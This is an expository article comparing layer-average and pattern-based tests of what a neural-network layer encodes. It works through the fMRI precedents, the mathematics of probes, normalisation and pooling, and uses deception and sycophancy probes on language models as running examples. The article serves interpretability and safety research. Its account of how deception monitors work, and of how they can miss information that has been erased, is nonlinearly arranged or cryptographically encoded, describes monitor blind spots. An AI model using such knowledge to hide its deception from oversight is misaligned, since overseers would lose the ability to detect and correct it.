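# Layer Averages and Activation Patterns: Testing What a Neural Network Layer Encodes

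## Layers, activations and the two kinds of comparison

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of stages called layers. The numbers a layer produces for an input are its activations, and anyone who has the model's weights can record them. Safety researchers record them to find out whether a layer encodes something about the model's situation or conduct, such as whether the model is lying or believes it is being tested. They have two basic tests. A mean-level test averages the layer's activations into one number per input and compares that number between two conditions. A pattern test keeps the activations separate and looks for a difference in how they are arranged across the layer. The two tests can give opposite results for the same layer and data. Both come from brain imaging, where researchers faced the same choice years earlier.

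### One vector per token and layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through its layers. In the transformer, the design behind current large language models, each layer has two parts. The first part contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's list to another's. The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a small network that processes each token's list separately.

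Each part adds its result to the list rather than replacing it, so at any depth the list equals the token's original numbers plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself; later layers read from it what earlier layers have written. After the last layer, a final step converts the total into a prediction of the next token.

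An activation vector, in the simplest case, is the residual stream at one token after one layer. Each coordinate of the vector is a unit. Elhage and colleagues put the number of units at hundreds in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage by AI models, writes $h_\ell(x_t) \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ of a transcript $x$, in a model with $d$ units per layer. A 50-token prompt in a model with 96 layers, the depth of GPT-3, therefore yields 4,800 activation vectors, 50 per layer. Before either test can start, the researcher has to choose a layer and either a token position or a way to combine positions. The probes in *Telling FIBS*, for example, use only six layers, spaced between 30% and 90% of the model's depth.

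### Averaging a brain region or keeping its pattern

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. *Analyzing for information, not activation, to exploit high-resolution fMRI* (Kriegeskorte and Bandettini, 2007) distinguishes two ways to analyse the result. Conventional, activation-based analysis tests whether a region as a whole becomes more active, by averaging the signal over all the region's voxels or blurring the brain map until neighbouring voxels look alike. Functional regions of the cortex are much larger than a voxel and single voxels are noisy, so combining neighbours strengthens any signal they share. Information-based analysis tests whether the region's activity pattern depends statistically on the experimental condition, whether or not its average activity changes.

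They illustrated the difference with a simulated region of 113 voxels under two conditions. The regional average hardly changed between the conditions, and no single voxel changed significantly, but a multivariate test on all 113 voxels together showed a significant difference.

The best-known demonstration in real brains is an older study, *Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex* (2001). Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues scanned six people while they looked at faces, cats, five kinds of man-made object and scrambled nonsense pictures. Earlier work had found an area on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds most strongly to faces, and some researchers interpreted it as a specialised face module. Haxby and colleagues split each person's data into two halves and checked whether the pattern for, say, chairs in one half correlated better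 with the pattern for chairs in the other half than with the pattern for shoes. It did in 96% of these pairwise comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

That result alone could have come from the strongly responding areas. So for each pair of categories, they removed every voxel that responded most strongly to either one and reran the comparison. Accuracy fell only to 94%, and faces were still identified without error. When they also removed the adjacent voxels, in case signal had spilled over, accuracy was still 92%. The exclusion changed with each pair and was broader than the "fusiform face area" that later summaries often say was left out, so the result is somewhat stronger than those summaries suggest. The pattern in the voxels that responded most to faces was also enough, by itself, to identify the category in view with 83% accuracy. Averaging that region's activity would have shown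 that it responds most to faces, but would have missed most of the information its pattern carried about chairs and cats.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, add a reason to care about patterns that goes beyond sensitivity. A region's mean signal probably has no function of its own, whereas neuroscientists widely assume that the brain codes information in joint activity across many neurons. (They also deny that whatever a researcher can decode from a region is something the region represents, which is a separate matter.)

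Kleinschmidt (2007) objected to this division, arguing that multivariate analyses are a special case of the general methods for analysing signal changes and that they gain sensitivity by giving up spatial resolution. He had a point mathematically, since the average is one of many ways to summarise the pattern. But the distinction is still worth keeping, because the choice of summary determines what a study can find.

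### From voxels to units

A network layer is in some respects easier to study than a brain region, because the researcher can read every unit exactly. Cowell and Cottrell trained a network model on six of the picture categories from an earlier fMRI study and ran pattern analyses on its object-encoding layer. The results were consistent with those of Haxby and colleagues, and also with those of a second fMRI study that seemed to contradict them. Since the same layer could produce both sets of findings, researchers should be wary of inferring a theory of the brain directly from a pattern result.

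The method that most AI researchers use today has a different origin. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, started from a puzzle in information theory. A layer can never contain more information about the input than the layer before it, yet the later layers of an image classifier are more useful for naming what is in the picture. To measure this usefulness, they attached a small linear classifier, called a probe, to each layer and trained it to predict the image's class from that layer's activations alone. The probes had no influence on the network, and Alain and Bengio compared them to thermometers placed at many points. They noted that a probe can also be trained on labels other than the network's own classes, and so can be used to test whether a part of the model contains any information about a chosen factor.

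In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probes' error fell from 99% at the raw image to 31% at the last block, with almost no increases along the way. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than the image itself, so the probes were measuring how easily a linear classifier can use that information. Probes can also succeed on layers that have learned nothing. In a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% to 2% through layers with random weights.

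The two lines of work have since merged. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats probes and the decoding models of neuroscience as one family of methods, and describes brain pattern analysis as a shift from studying where activity rises or falls to studying what information it contains. In *Decoding Probing*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) treated the language model as the brain. They fed GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which was grammatical, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". Then they trained a classifier at each layer to distinguish the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. Across dozens of grammatical tasks, the information needed to do this increased over roughly the first third of the layers and declined slightly after that.

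### What counts as a region in a network

Researchers usually treat a whole layer as the counterpart of a brain region, but they can also analyze other parts of the network. He and colleagues also decoded grammaticality from single attention heads in GPT-2 XL, and found that the scores rose and fell with depth, whereas scores from the residual stream had risen gradually. Researchers can also select a set of neurons, the internal units of an MLP, which typically outnumber the units of the residual stream four to one. For layers with millions of features, Alain and Bengio fitted their probes to a fixed random subset.

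The units in these regions have no meaningful spatial arrangement. Smoothing in brain imaging relies on the fact that neighbouring voxels in the cortex often do related work, but units 17 and 18 of a layer are neighbours only in the numbering. If someone shuffled the units and reordered the connecting weights to match, the network's computation would stay the same. Blurring across adjacent units therefore makes no sense, and a language model's layer has no direct counterpart to the "searchlight" of brain imaging, a small sphere that moves through the brain and tests the local pattern at each stop. Image networks are a partial exception because their features have positions in the picture. The numbering also doesn't carry over between models, so corresponding neurons in two separately trained copies of one network may have entirely different roles.

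The difficulty is greater for the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, mixing all the units together, and adjust the weights so that the model behaves as before. A linear classifier retrained on the rotated vectors could separate the conditions just as well, but the average over units would generally change. Two versions of a model with identical behaviour could therefore give different results on a mean-level test. The units of trained models turn out to be less arbitrary than this theory implies, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes to Adam, a common training algorithm. Even so, averaging them lacks the justification that shared location and function give to averaging over a brain region.

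### Honest and deceptive answers, and three different averages

An experiment on deception illustrates both tests. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had language models of several sizes argue for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained a linear probe at each layer to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model and then dropped slightly. Peak accuracy was near chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for larger ones and above 90% for larger models trained to reason. The experiment counted an argument as deceptive if the prompt had told the model to argue for a wrong answer, and the researchers concede that this may not capture true deception.

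The best layer varies between models. In a similar experiment that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes as its starting point, accuracy peaked around layer 14 in one model and layer 21 in another. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that layer 8 of 26 was best for a small model from Google's Gemma 3 family.

In a simplified version of the design, a model answers 200 questions twice, once honestly and once deceptively, and the researcher saves the activation vector at one layer, at the last token of each answer. If the layer has 4,000 units, the data form a grid with 400 rows, one per answer, and 4,000 columns, one per unit. A mean-level test averages each row and compares the 200 averages from honest answers with the 200 from deceptive answers, while a pattern test uses the full rows.

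The phrase "mean activation" can refer to three different operations on such data, and only one of them produces a layer average.

| Average over | What remains | Name |
|---|---|---|
| the units of a layer | one number per answer | layer average |
| the tokens of an answer | one vector of 4,000 numbers per answer | mean-pooled activation vector |
| all answers in one condition | one vector of 4,000 numbers per condition | class centroid |

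A class centroid has a separate value for every unit, and so does the difference between two centroids, which is called the difference-in-means direction. A test that uses this direction is therefore a pattern test, despite its name. When a paper reports a difference in mean activation, the quickest way to tell which kind of comparison it makes is to count how many numbers are left after the averaging.

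Averaging over tokens, one form of token pooling, is done before the grid is built. It keeps all the units but loses where in the answer a signal occurred. Studies differ in whether they average. He and colleagues read only the last token of each sentence in GPT-2 XL, because all the preceding tokens have influenced it. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* does the same with answers, on the grounds that by then the model has fully committed to an honest or a deceptive strategy. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a probe scores the average over the model's whole response. Boxo and colleagues found that combining positions made their probes worse, and kept only the last position.

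A compromise is to let the probe learn how much weight to give each token, as one of the probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does. The same paper shows scores for individual tokens in a deceptive answer and an honest counterpart that differs only in the persona set by the system prompt. Such scores let a researcher see where in an answer the signal is before deciding how to pool.

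## What is lost when activations are averaged

In the deception example, 400 answers with 4,000 activations each give 1.6 million numbers, which a researcher can summarise in more or less detail. The fullest description is the distribution of activation vectors in each condition, which shows where the honest and deceptive answers lie in the 4,000-dimensional space, how far they scatter and in what shape. The class centroids keep only the mean vector of each condition. A mean-level test averages each centroid over its units and compares the two resulting numbers.

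Conditions with the same distribution have the same centroids, and conditions with the same centroids have the same layer averages. Neither implication runs backwards.

### The layer average as a projection

Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the two centroids, $\Delta = \mu_A - \mu_B$ their difference, and $\mathbf{1}$ the all-ones vector, whose $d$ coordinates all equal 1. The dot product of an activation vector $x$ with $\mathbf{1}$ adds up the units, so the layer average is $\mathbf{1}\cdot x/d$. Averaging over answers first or over units first gives the same result, and the gap between the layer averages of the two conditions is therefore

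$$\frac{\mathbf{1}\cdot\Delta}{d} = \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\theta}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\Delta$ and $\mathbf{1}$. In other words, a mean-level test measures $\Delta$ along one fixed line and discards everything at right angles to it. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, derive the same relation for a single vector: subtracting the mean from every unit removes the vector's projection on the all-ones direction and nothing else.

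A layer of four units could have centroids (1, 3, 1, 3) in one condition and (3, 1, 3, 1) in the other. The centroids are 4 apart, yet both average 2, because two units rise by 2 and two fall by 2. Averaging only the first and third units would give 1 in the first condition and 3 in the second. The same formula covers this case, with weights of one for the chosen units and zero for the rest. A researcher who chooses those units because they rose has used the labels to set the weights. This amounts to fitting a crude probe, which needs held-out data like any other probe.

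If nothing is known about the direction of the difference $\Delta$, we can treat all directions as equally likely. The squared cosines between $\Delta$ and any $d$ perpendicular axes sum to 1, so each has an expected value of $1/d$. In a layer of 4,096 units, the expected share of squared length that survives averaging is 1/4096, or about 0.024%. The surviving length is typically about 1/64 of the original.

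Averaging shrinks the noise (the variation among answers in the same condition) as well as the difference between conditions, so a smaller difference is not always harder to detect. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and independent across units, with the same standard deviation in each, and the centroids are six standard deviations apart. The best linear rule then sorts 99.9% of answers correctly. For a typical random direction, the layer averages of the two conditions differ by only 6/64, or about 0.09, of the layer average's own standard deviation, and a threshold on the average sorts about 52% of answers correctly. With 200 answers per condition, the standard error of that difference is about 0.1 standard deviations, so the mean-level test would usually find no significant difference. A researcher would need roughly 1,800 answers per condition for an 80% chance of a significant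 result at the usual 5% level.

Hidden vectors in trained networks need not be oriented like random ones. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and measured the angle between each hidden vector and the all-ones direction. In six of the models the average angle was between 88.7 and 90.0 degrees, about what one would expect for any fixed direction in a space with this many dimensions. In GPT-2 XL it was 101.5 degrees, which means that roughly 4% of the squared length lies along the all-ones direction.

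These angles describe whole activation vectors, though, and the difference between two conditions is usually much shorter than the vectors. In a vector of length 100, a tilt of one degree produces a component of about 1.7, which could be most of a class difference of length 2. The measurements make it unlikely that these models encode much in the layer average, but they can't rule it out for a particular pair of conditions. Computing $\cos\theta$ for the two centroids tests that pair directly, within the limits of sampling error in the centroids.

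### What normalisation does to the average

The argument so far concerns what a researcher can detect. Whether later parts of the network can detect the layer average depends on the normalization step between the residual stream and the parts that take it as input. According to *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, practically all transformer-based large language models use either LayerNorm or RMSNorm for this step.

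LayerNorm treats each vector separately. It computes the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the vector's units, replaces each unit $x_i$ with $(x_i - m)/s$, then multiplies by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) prove in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* that subtracting the mean removes the vector's all-ones component. The vector's $d$ units sum to $dm$, so subtracting $m$ from each brings the sum to zero. Dividing by $s$ then sets the vector's length to $\sqrt{d}$.

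RMSNorm skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root mean square of the units. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes the difference geometrically: before the gain is applied, LayerNorm projects a vector onto the space of mean-zero vectors and then onto a sphere, while RMSNorm projects it directly onto a sphere.

In the four-unit example, LayerNorm, before gain and bias, turns (1, 3, 1, 3) into (–1, 1, –1, 1) and (3, 1, 3, 1) into (1, –1, 1, –1), so it preserves the pattern that the average missed. Adding 1 to every unit of the first vector gives (2, 4, 2, 4) and raises the average from 2 to 3. A mean-level test would register that change, but LayerNorm maps the new vector to the same (–1, 1, –1, 1).

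In a LayerNorm model, the layer average of the residual stream measures the one component that no later part of the network can read. The *further comments* in the documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models, explain that a LayerNorm precedes every reading of the stream, so the model never uses the all-ones direction and in effect has one dimension fewer. The learned gain and bias cannot restore the lost component, as Gupta and colleagues point out, because they are fixed while the subtracted mean varies from vector to vector. GPT-2 XL, the only network in their sample with a sizeable layer average, is a LayerNorm model and so removes that average at each reading.

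A significant mean-level result in such a model is still informative, because earlier layers may have written something correlated with the condition into the all-ones direction. An outside observer can decode that information there, but the network cannot use it through that direction.

Because the all-ones component of the residual stream doesn't affect a LayerNorm model's output, software can remove it. TransformerLens does this by centring the weights that write to the residual stream, a processing step listed in its *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module. After centring, every layer average of the residual stream is zero, up to rounding, for every input. Two researchers could therefore load the same LayerNorm model, get identical text from it and reach opposite results on a mean-level test because only one of them had centred the weights.

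The average also depends on where it is measured. Between the standardising step and the gain, it is zero for all inputs. After the gain and bias, it is generally nonzero and is a weighted sum of the standardised units, with the learned gains as weights. A layer average recorded there measures $\Delta$ along a different direction from one recorded in the raw stream.

RMSNorm does not remove the all-ones component, so later layers can read it. A mean-level difference in one of Meta's Llama models, which use RMSNorm, could therefore reflect something the network uses later. But RMSNorm does not single out this direction, so there is no reason to expect a safety-relevant variable to lie along it. The raw average also depends on the vector's length as well as its direction. Doubling a vector doubles its average but leaves the RMSNorm output unchanged. Before the gain is applied, the average of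 an RMSNorm output equals the cosine of the angle between the vector and the all-ones direction, which is 0.89 for both (1, 3, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 3, 1). A study of what the next layer receives should compare this cosine instead of the raw average.

None of this applies to the neurons inside an MLP. In a standard MLP, their values go into the next weight matrix without normalisation, and if the activation function sets negative values to zero, the average over neurons is a reasonable measure of overall activity. This average is probably the closest equivalent in a transformer to the mean activation of a brain region.

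### Averages of magnitudes

Positive and negative changes cancel in a plain average. Averaging absolute values, or comparing the norms (lengths) of the vectors, recovers some of the differences lost this way. If the vectors are (1, –1, 1, –1) in one condition and (3, –3, 3, –3) in the other, the layer average is zero in both, but the mean absolute value rises from 1 to 3 and the norm from 2 to 6. Magnitudes can even separate conditions with identical centroids, for instance when the sign of the whole vector varies at random within each condition. But they cannot distinguish rearrangements of the same values, such as (1, 3, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 3, 1), which have the same mean absolute value and the same norm.

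Norms in a language model also vary for reasons unrelated to the comparison. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that norms in GPT-2 XL grow by about 4.5% per layer on average, which compounds to about eightfold over 48 layers, so norms are comparable only within a layer. A few tokens also have very large norms. Gupta and colleagues found an average norm of 44 and a maximum of 3,288 in Llama 2 7B, so a single token can dominate the mean of a short answer.

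A norm difference can also have an uninteresting cause. *Transformers don't need LayerNorm at inference time* describes "entropy neurons", which write to parts of the residual stream that don't affect how the model ranks possible next tokens. These neurons change the norm of the residual stream vector before the final LayerNorm. When the norm is larger, LayerNorm scales the whole vector down more, including the part that determines the prediction, and the probabilities become more even. If activations had larger norms on deceptive answers than on honest ones, the model might simply be less confident when it argues for a wrong answer.

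### When the average is the stronger test

Averaging is exactly right in one case, when every unit shifts by the same amount in the same direction and the noise is independent across units. Suppose deception raises each of 4,096 units by 0.05 standard deviations. A single unit then sorts only 51% of answers correctly. Averaging keeps the shift at 0.05 and divides the noise by $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, so the conditions end up 3.2 standard deviations apart and a threshold on the average sorts 94.5% of answers correctly. Pooling neighbouring voxels works for the same reason.

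With unlimited data, a pattern test would do equally well because it would arrive at the best weights, which are equal. With 200 answers per condition, it must estimate 4,096 weights from noisy examples. Each coordinate of the estimated difference in means has a standard error of 0.1, twice the true shift, so most of the resulting direction is noise. The conditions are only about 1.4 standard deviations apart along that direction, and accuracy on new answers falls to about 76%. The average avoids this loss because it has no weights to estimate. A researcher could narrow the gap by forcing the pattern test's weights to be nearly equal, but that would require making the mean-level test's assumption in advance.

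The advantage of averaging depends heavily on the noise being independent across units. If every pair of units has a noise correlation of just 0.1, averaging cannot reduce the standard deviation below about 0.32, however many units there are, and the accuracy of the average drops from 94.5% to about 53%. No linear pattern test can do better, because equal weights are still optimal. The favourable case also assumes an equal shift in every unit, which normalisation removes in the residual stream of a LayerNorm model. This assumption is more natural for voxels that share a blood supply, or for the neurons of an MLP.

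### Two units with correlated noise

Correlated noise can also help a pattern test, as an example with two units shows. Suppose the class difference is $\Delta = (0.5, -0.5)$, so that one unit is higher in condition A and the other is lower. The noise in each unit is normal with variance 1, the correlation between the two is 0.9, and the conditions are equally common. A threshold on the average of the two units identifies the condition correctly 50% of the time, a threshold on one unit about 60%, and a threshold on the difference between the units about 87%.

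To derive these figures, consider any linear score $w\cdot x$. The two conditions have mean scores $w\cdot\Delta$ apart, and the variance of the score within a condition is $w^\top\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. With the threshold halfway between the means, a mistake occurs when the noise carries an answer across half the gap. The accuracy is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|w\cdot\Delta|}{2\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

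where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For the average, $w\cdot\Delta = 0$ and the accuracy is $\Phi(0) = 50\%$. For one unit the gap is 0.5 and the variance 1, giving $\Phi(0.25) \approx 60\%$. For the difference between the units the gap is 1. The variance is $1 + 1 - 2(0.9) = 0.2$, because most of the noise is common to both units and cancels, and the accuracy is $\Phi(1.118) \approx 87\%$.

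Can any other weighting do better? By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $(w\cdot\Delta)^2$ is at most $(w^\top\Sigma w)(\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta)$, with equality when $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. The best linear accuracy is thus $\Phi(D/2)$, where

$$D = \sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}$$

is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance between the centroids measured relative to the noise in each direction. In the example the inverse covariance matrix has $1/0.19$ on the diagonal and $-0.9/0.19$ off it, so $D^2 = (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.45)/0.19 = 5$. Half of $\sqrt{5}$ is 1.118, which matches the difference between the units, so that score is already the best possible.

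Correlation between units can help or hurt classification, depending on how it aligns with the difference between the classes. In every case below, classification from a single unit is about 60% accurate.

| Class difference | Score | Noise correlation 0.9 | No correlation | Noise correlation –0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, –0.5) | average | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| (0.5, –0.5) | difference | 87% | 64% | 60% |
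| (0.5, 0.5) | average | 60% | 64% | 87% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | difference | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A unit can be useful even if its own distribution is the same in both conditions. If the class difference is changed to (0.5, 0) and the correlation stays at 0.9, the second unit carries no information by itself, and the first still gives 60% accuracy. Subtracting 0.9 times the second unit from the first raises accuracy to about 72%, because it cancels most of the first unit's noise. The centroids alone don't show this gain because they contain $\Delta$ but not $\Sigma$. A difference-in-means direction, which sets $w = \Delta$, would give the second unit zero weight and stay at 60%.

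Neuroscientists have argued over how much correlated noise matters in practice. Bejjanki, Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues (2017), in *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification*, observe that most theories attribute the success of pattern analysis to pooling many weakly selective voxels, and suggest that correlated noise may also contribute importantly. Calderini, Berberian and Thivierge (2019), in *Linearly optimal Fisher discriminant analysis of neuronal activity*, analysed a two-unit model to find when correlation improves discrimination and when it impairs it, because earlier results conflicted. Zhang, Wei and Kay (2020), in *Understanding multivariate brain activity*, still described the influence of noise correlations on pattern analysis of fMRI data as unclear.

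In a network, "noise" is everything that varies from answer to answer within a condition, such as topic, wording and length, because there is no measurement error and the same input gives the same activations apart from rounding. These properties typically affect many units at once, so strong correlations between units are expected. This variation also differs between datasets, so weights that cancel it among trivia questions may not cancel it among lines of computer code.

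### What equal centroids rule out

A pattern test may still succeed when the layer averages are equal. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which develops a method for erasing a concept from a model's activations, proves exactly what happens to linear probes when the centroids themselves are equal.

The theorem concerns linear predictors, which have the form $b + w\cdot x$, and loss functions, which assign a penalty to each prediction given the true label. A loss is convex if the penalty for the midpoint of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises. The theorem states that the class centroids are equal if and only if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor does better than the best constant predictor, which ignores the activations.

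One direction follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. For any linear predictor, the average loss on the honest answers is therefore at least the loss of its average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is its output at the honest centroid. The same holds for the deceptive answers. If the two centroids coincide, the predictor gives the same output, $c$, at both, so its total loss is at least that of a predictor that always outputs $c$.

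For the other direction it is enough to look at cross-entropy. Let $Z$ be 1 for deceptive answers and 0 for honest ones, and let $p$ be the share of deceptive answers. The best constant predictor gives every answer the probability $p$. If no linear predictor improves on it, a small change in the weights cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative with respect to the weights must be zero when all the weights are zero:

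$$\mathbb{E}[(p - Z)X] = 0.$$

Rearranging gives $p\,\mathbb{E}[X] = \mathbb{E}[ZX] = p\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = 1]$. The deceptive centroid therefore equals the mean of all the answers, so the honest one does too. Belrose and colleagues prove this for any number of classes. They also show that the centroids are equal exactly when every unit has zero covariance with the label, and exactly when every linear score, including the layer average, has the same mean in each class.

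The theorem concerns exactly equal centroids, which samples almost never have. In a layer of 4,000 units with 200 answers per condition, chance alone makes the two sample centroids differ in virtually every unit. A linear probe can fit these chance differences in its training data, which is one reason to score probes on held-out data.

### Accuracy and AUROC are not convex losses

The guarantee covers convex losses, but researchers usually report accuracy or AUROC, which are not convex losses. A linear score can beat chance on both even when the centroids are equal. For example, suppose one activation is –1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3 in class A, and 1 with probability 2/3 and –2 with probability 1/3 in class B. Both means are zero, but a rule that assigns negative values to A and positive values to B is right 67% of the time.

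Logistic regression would miss this difference. At a weight of zero, the effects of the two thirds of cases at distance 1 and the third at distance 2 on the slope of the loss cancel out. Because the loss is strictly convex, any other weight is worse, so the fitted weight is zero and the probe gives every case a probability of one half. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, whatever its distance from the threshold. A threshold can also be right more than 67% of the time when the means are equal. If class A is –1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01, and class B again mirrors it, the means are still equal and the threshold is right 99% of the time. A test that compares means can therefore miss a difference between the classes because of rare extreme values.

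Whether high values appear to indicate A or B depends on the measure. In the first example, the 67% rule assigns high values to B, but a randomly drawn B exceeds a randomly drawn A only when B is 1 and A is –1, which has a probability of 4/9. Using the value as the score, with B as the positive class, therefore gives an AUROC of 0.44, which is below chance. Reversing the score gives 0.56.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, note the gap between the theorem and AUROC in a study of medical-image data from which they had erased a sensitive attribute. They also warn against misreading an AUROC of exactly 0.5. When the centroids are equal on the fitting data, a logistic probe trained to its optimum on those data outputs a constant, so its AUROC there is 0.5 by construction. This result is not evidence about new data, and the label may still be readable within subgroups.

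*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a discrepancy in the other direction. A classifier that always gives the correct one of two equally common labels a probability of 51% has perfect accuracy, but its cross-entropy is about 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 of a coin toss. A linear classifier with unlimited weights could scale them up and become confident, so the example matters mainly for probes whose weights are restricted, as they often are to prevent overfitting. Such a probe can have a loss close to that of a constant predictor even when its accuracy is well above chance.

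### A distinction that only a nonlinear probe finds

The exclusive-or arrangement hides a difference more thoroughly. Suppose one unit in a layer is 1 when a statement is true and –1 when it is false, and another is 1 when the model affirms the statement and –1 when it denies it. Honest answers then lie at (1, 1) and (–1, –1), and deceptive ones at (1, –1) and (–1, 1). If all four cases are equally common, the honest and deceptive centroids are both (0, 0). Each unit by itself has the same distribution in both conditions, and all four points have the same norm and the same mean absolute value. The conditions differ only in whether the two units have equal values, as in honest answers, or opposite values, as in deceptive ones.

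The theorem implies that logistic regression can do no better than a constant here. (A straight line can still separate one of the four clusters from the other three and score 75% accuracy, but again the theorem's guarantee does not cover accuracy.) A probe with one small hidden layer can separate the conditions perfectly. Its first hidden unit computes $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2)$ and its second computes $\max(0,\, -x_1 - x_2)$. Their sum is 2 for every honest answer and 0 for every deceptive one, so a threshold at 1 separates the two.

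In this case, that sum is twice the absolute value of the layer average. The average is 1 or –1 for honest answers and always 0 for deceptive ones, so even this most drastic summary preserves the distinction. The mean-level test misses it because it compares only the mean of those averages across honest answers with the mean across deceptive ones. Plotting each answer's layer average would have revealed the difference.

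Ravfogel and colleagues use a similar four-cluster arrangement to show that two linear classifiers in sequence can recover a distinction that one can't. The first has a weight vector for each quadrant, (1, 1), (–1, 1), (–1, –1) and (1, –1), and picks the quadrant with the highest score. The second maps the quadrant to the label. This works because picking the highest score is a nonlinear step.

They found the same thing in real activations. They took short biographies encoded by BERT, an older language model, and removed the gender information that a linear classifier could use, until such classifiers scored at most 2 percentage points above always guessing the more common gender. Classifiers that first sorted the biographies into four to eight groups still recovered gender perfectly. The researchers had trained the sorting step for that purpose, so the result shows that the information was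 still present, but not that an ordinary classifier would have found it. A network's later layers are also nonlinear, and the theorem does not rule out their using a distinction that a linear probe cannot find.

A nonlinear probe can detect more kinds of pattern than a linear one, but not every kind. Belrose and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, activations could encode a label cryptographically, so that no practical amount of computation would recover it. A nonlinear probe's failure therefore rules out only the kinds of pattern it could have learned from its training data.

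## How a pattern test is run on a layer

Many of the possible errors in a pattern test arise because a layer usually has many more units than the researcher has prompts.

### Writing the prompts

The two sets of prompts should differ in the intended variable and in as little else as possible. For its deception probes, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* placed each of 306 true facts in two conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 4,096 units per layer. One system prompt described the assistant as honest and the other as deceptive. Both conversations then had the same request for a fact, followed by the same true answer, cut off five words before its end so that it could still end truthfully or falsely.

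A probe trained on the system prompt would only have to recognise the word "deceptive". The study therefore used only the tokens of the truncated answer, 7 of 56 in one example. These tokens exclude the word but still carry some information about it, because attention passes information forward from earlier tokens.

Negative examples can also block a shortcut. The same study defined sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false claim, and 29% of its negative examples were replies that agreed with a user who was right. A probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify these. (The study did not report how the probes scored on them separately, so it can't say how far the shortcut contributed.)

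### Choosing tokens and pooling them

Let $a_1, \dots, a_T$ be the activation vectors at the chosen tokens and $w$ the probe's weights. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several pooling rules, including the main ones.

| Pooling | Score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| last token | $w\cdot a_T$ | depends on the model having gathered the evidence by the end |
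| mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t w\cdot a_t$ | suits a signal spread over the text, dilutes a brief one |
| maximum | $\max_t\, w\cdot a_t$ | catches a brief signal, but one outlier can decide the score |
| attention | $\sum_t \alpha_t\, w\cdot a_t$ | learns which tokens to weight, so has more to estimate |

In the last row, the token weights are

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q\cdot a_t)}{\sum_s \exp(q\cdot a_s)},$$

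where $q$ is a second vector that the probe learns together with $w$. If $q$ is zero, all tokens count equally and the rule reduces to the mean. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a larger version, which first passes each token's vector through a small network and then adds up the scores of several heads, each with its own $q$ and $w$.

For a linear probe, averaging the token vectors and then scoring the result gives the same value as scoring each token and then averaging the scores. The order matters when taking the maximum instead of the average. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes taking each unit's largest value across tokens separately, which can produce a vector that no single token had.

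No single rule for choosing or combining tokens works best in every case. In *Probing and Steering*, the probes that used every token did best at recognising high-stakes conversations from a new source, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.69 for last-token probes. Last-token probes did best on sycophancy, probably because the replies followed a template and differed only in their final words. The research group EleutherAI found that mean pooling did better than the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another. Its attention probes with eight heads mostly did better than mean pooling, while those with one head had mixed results.

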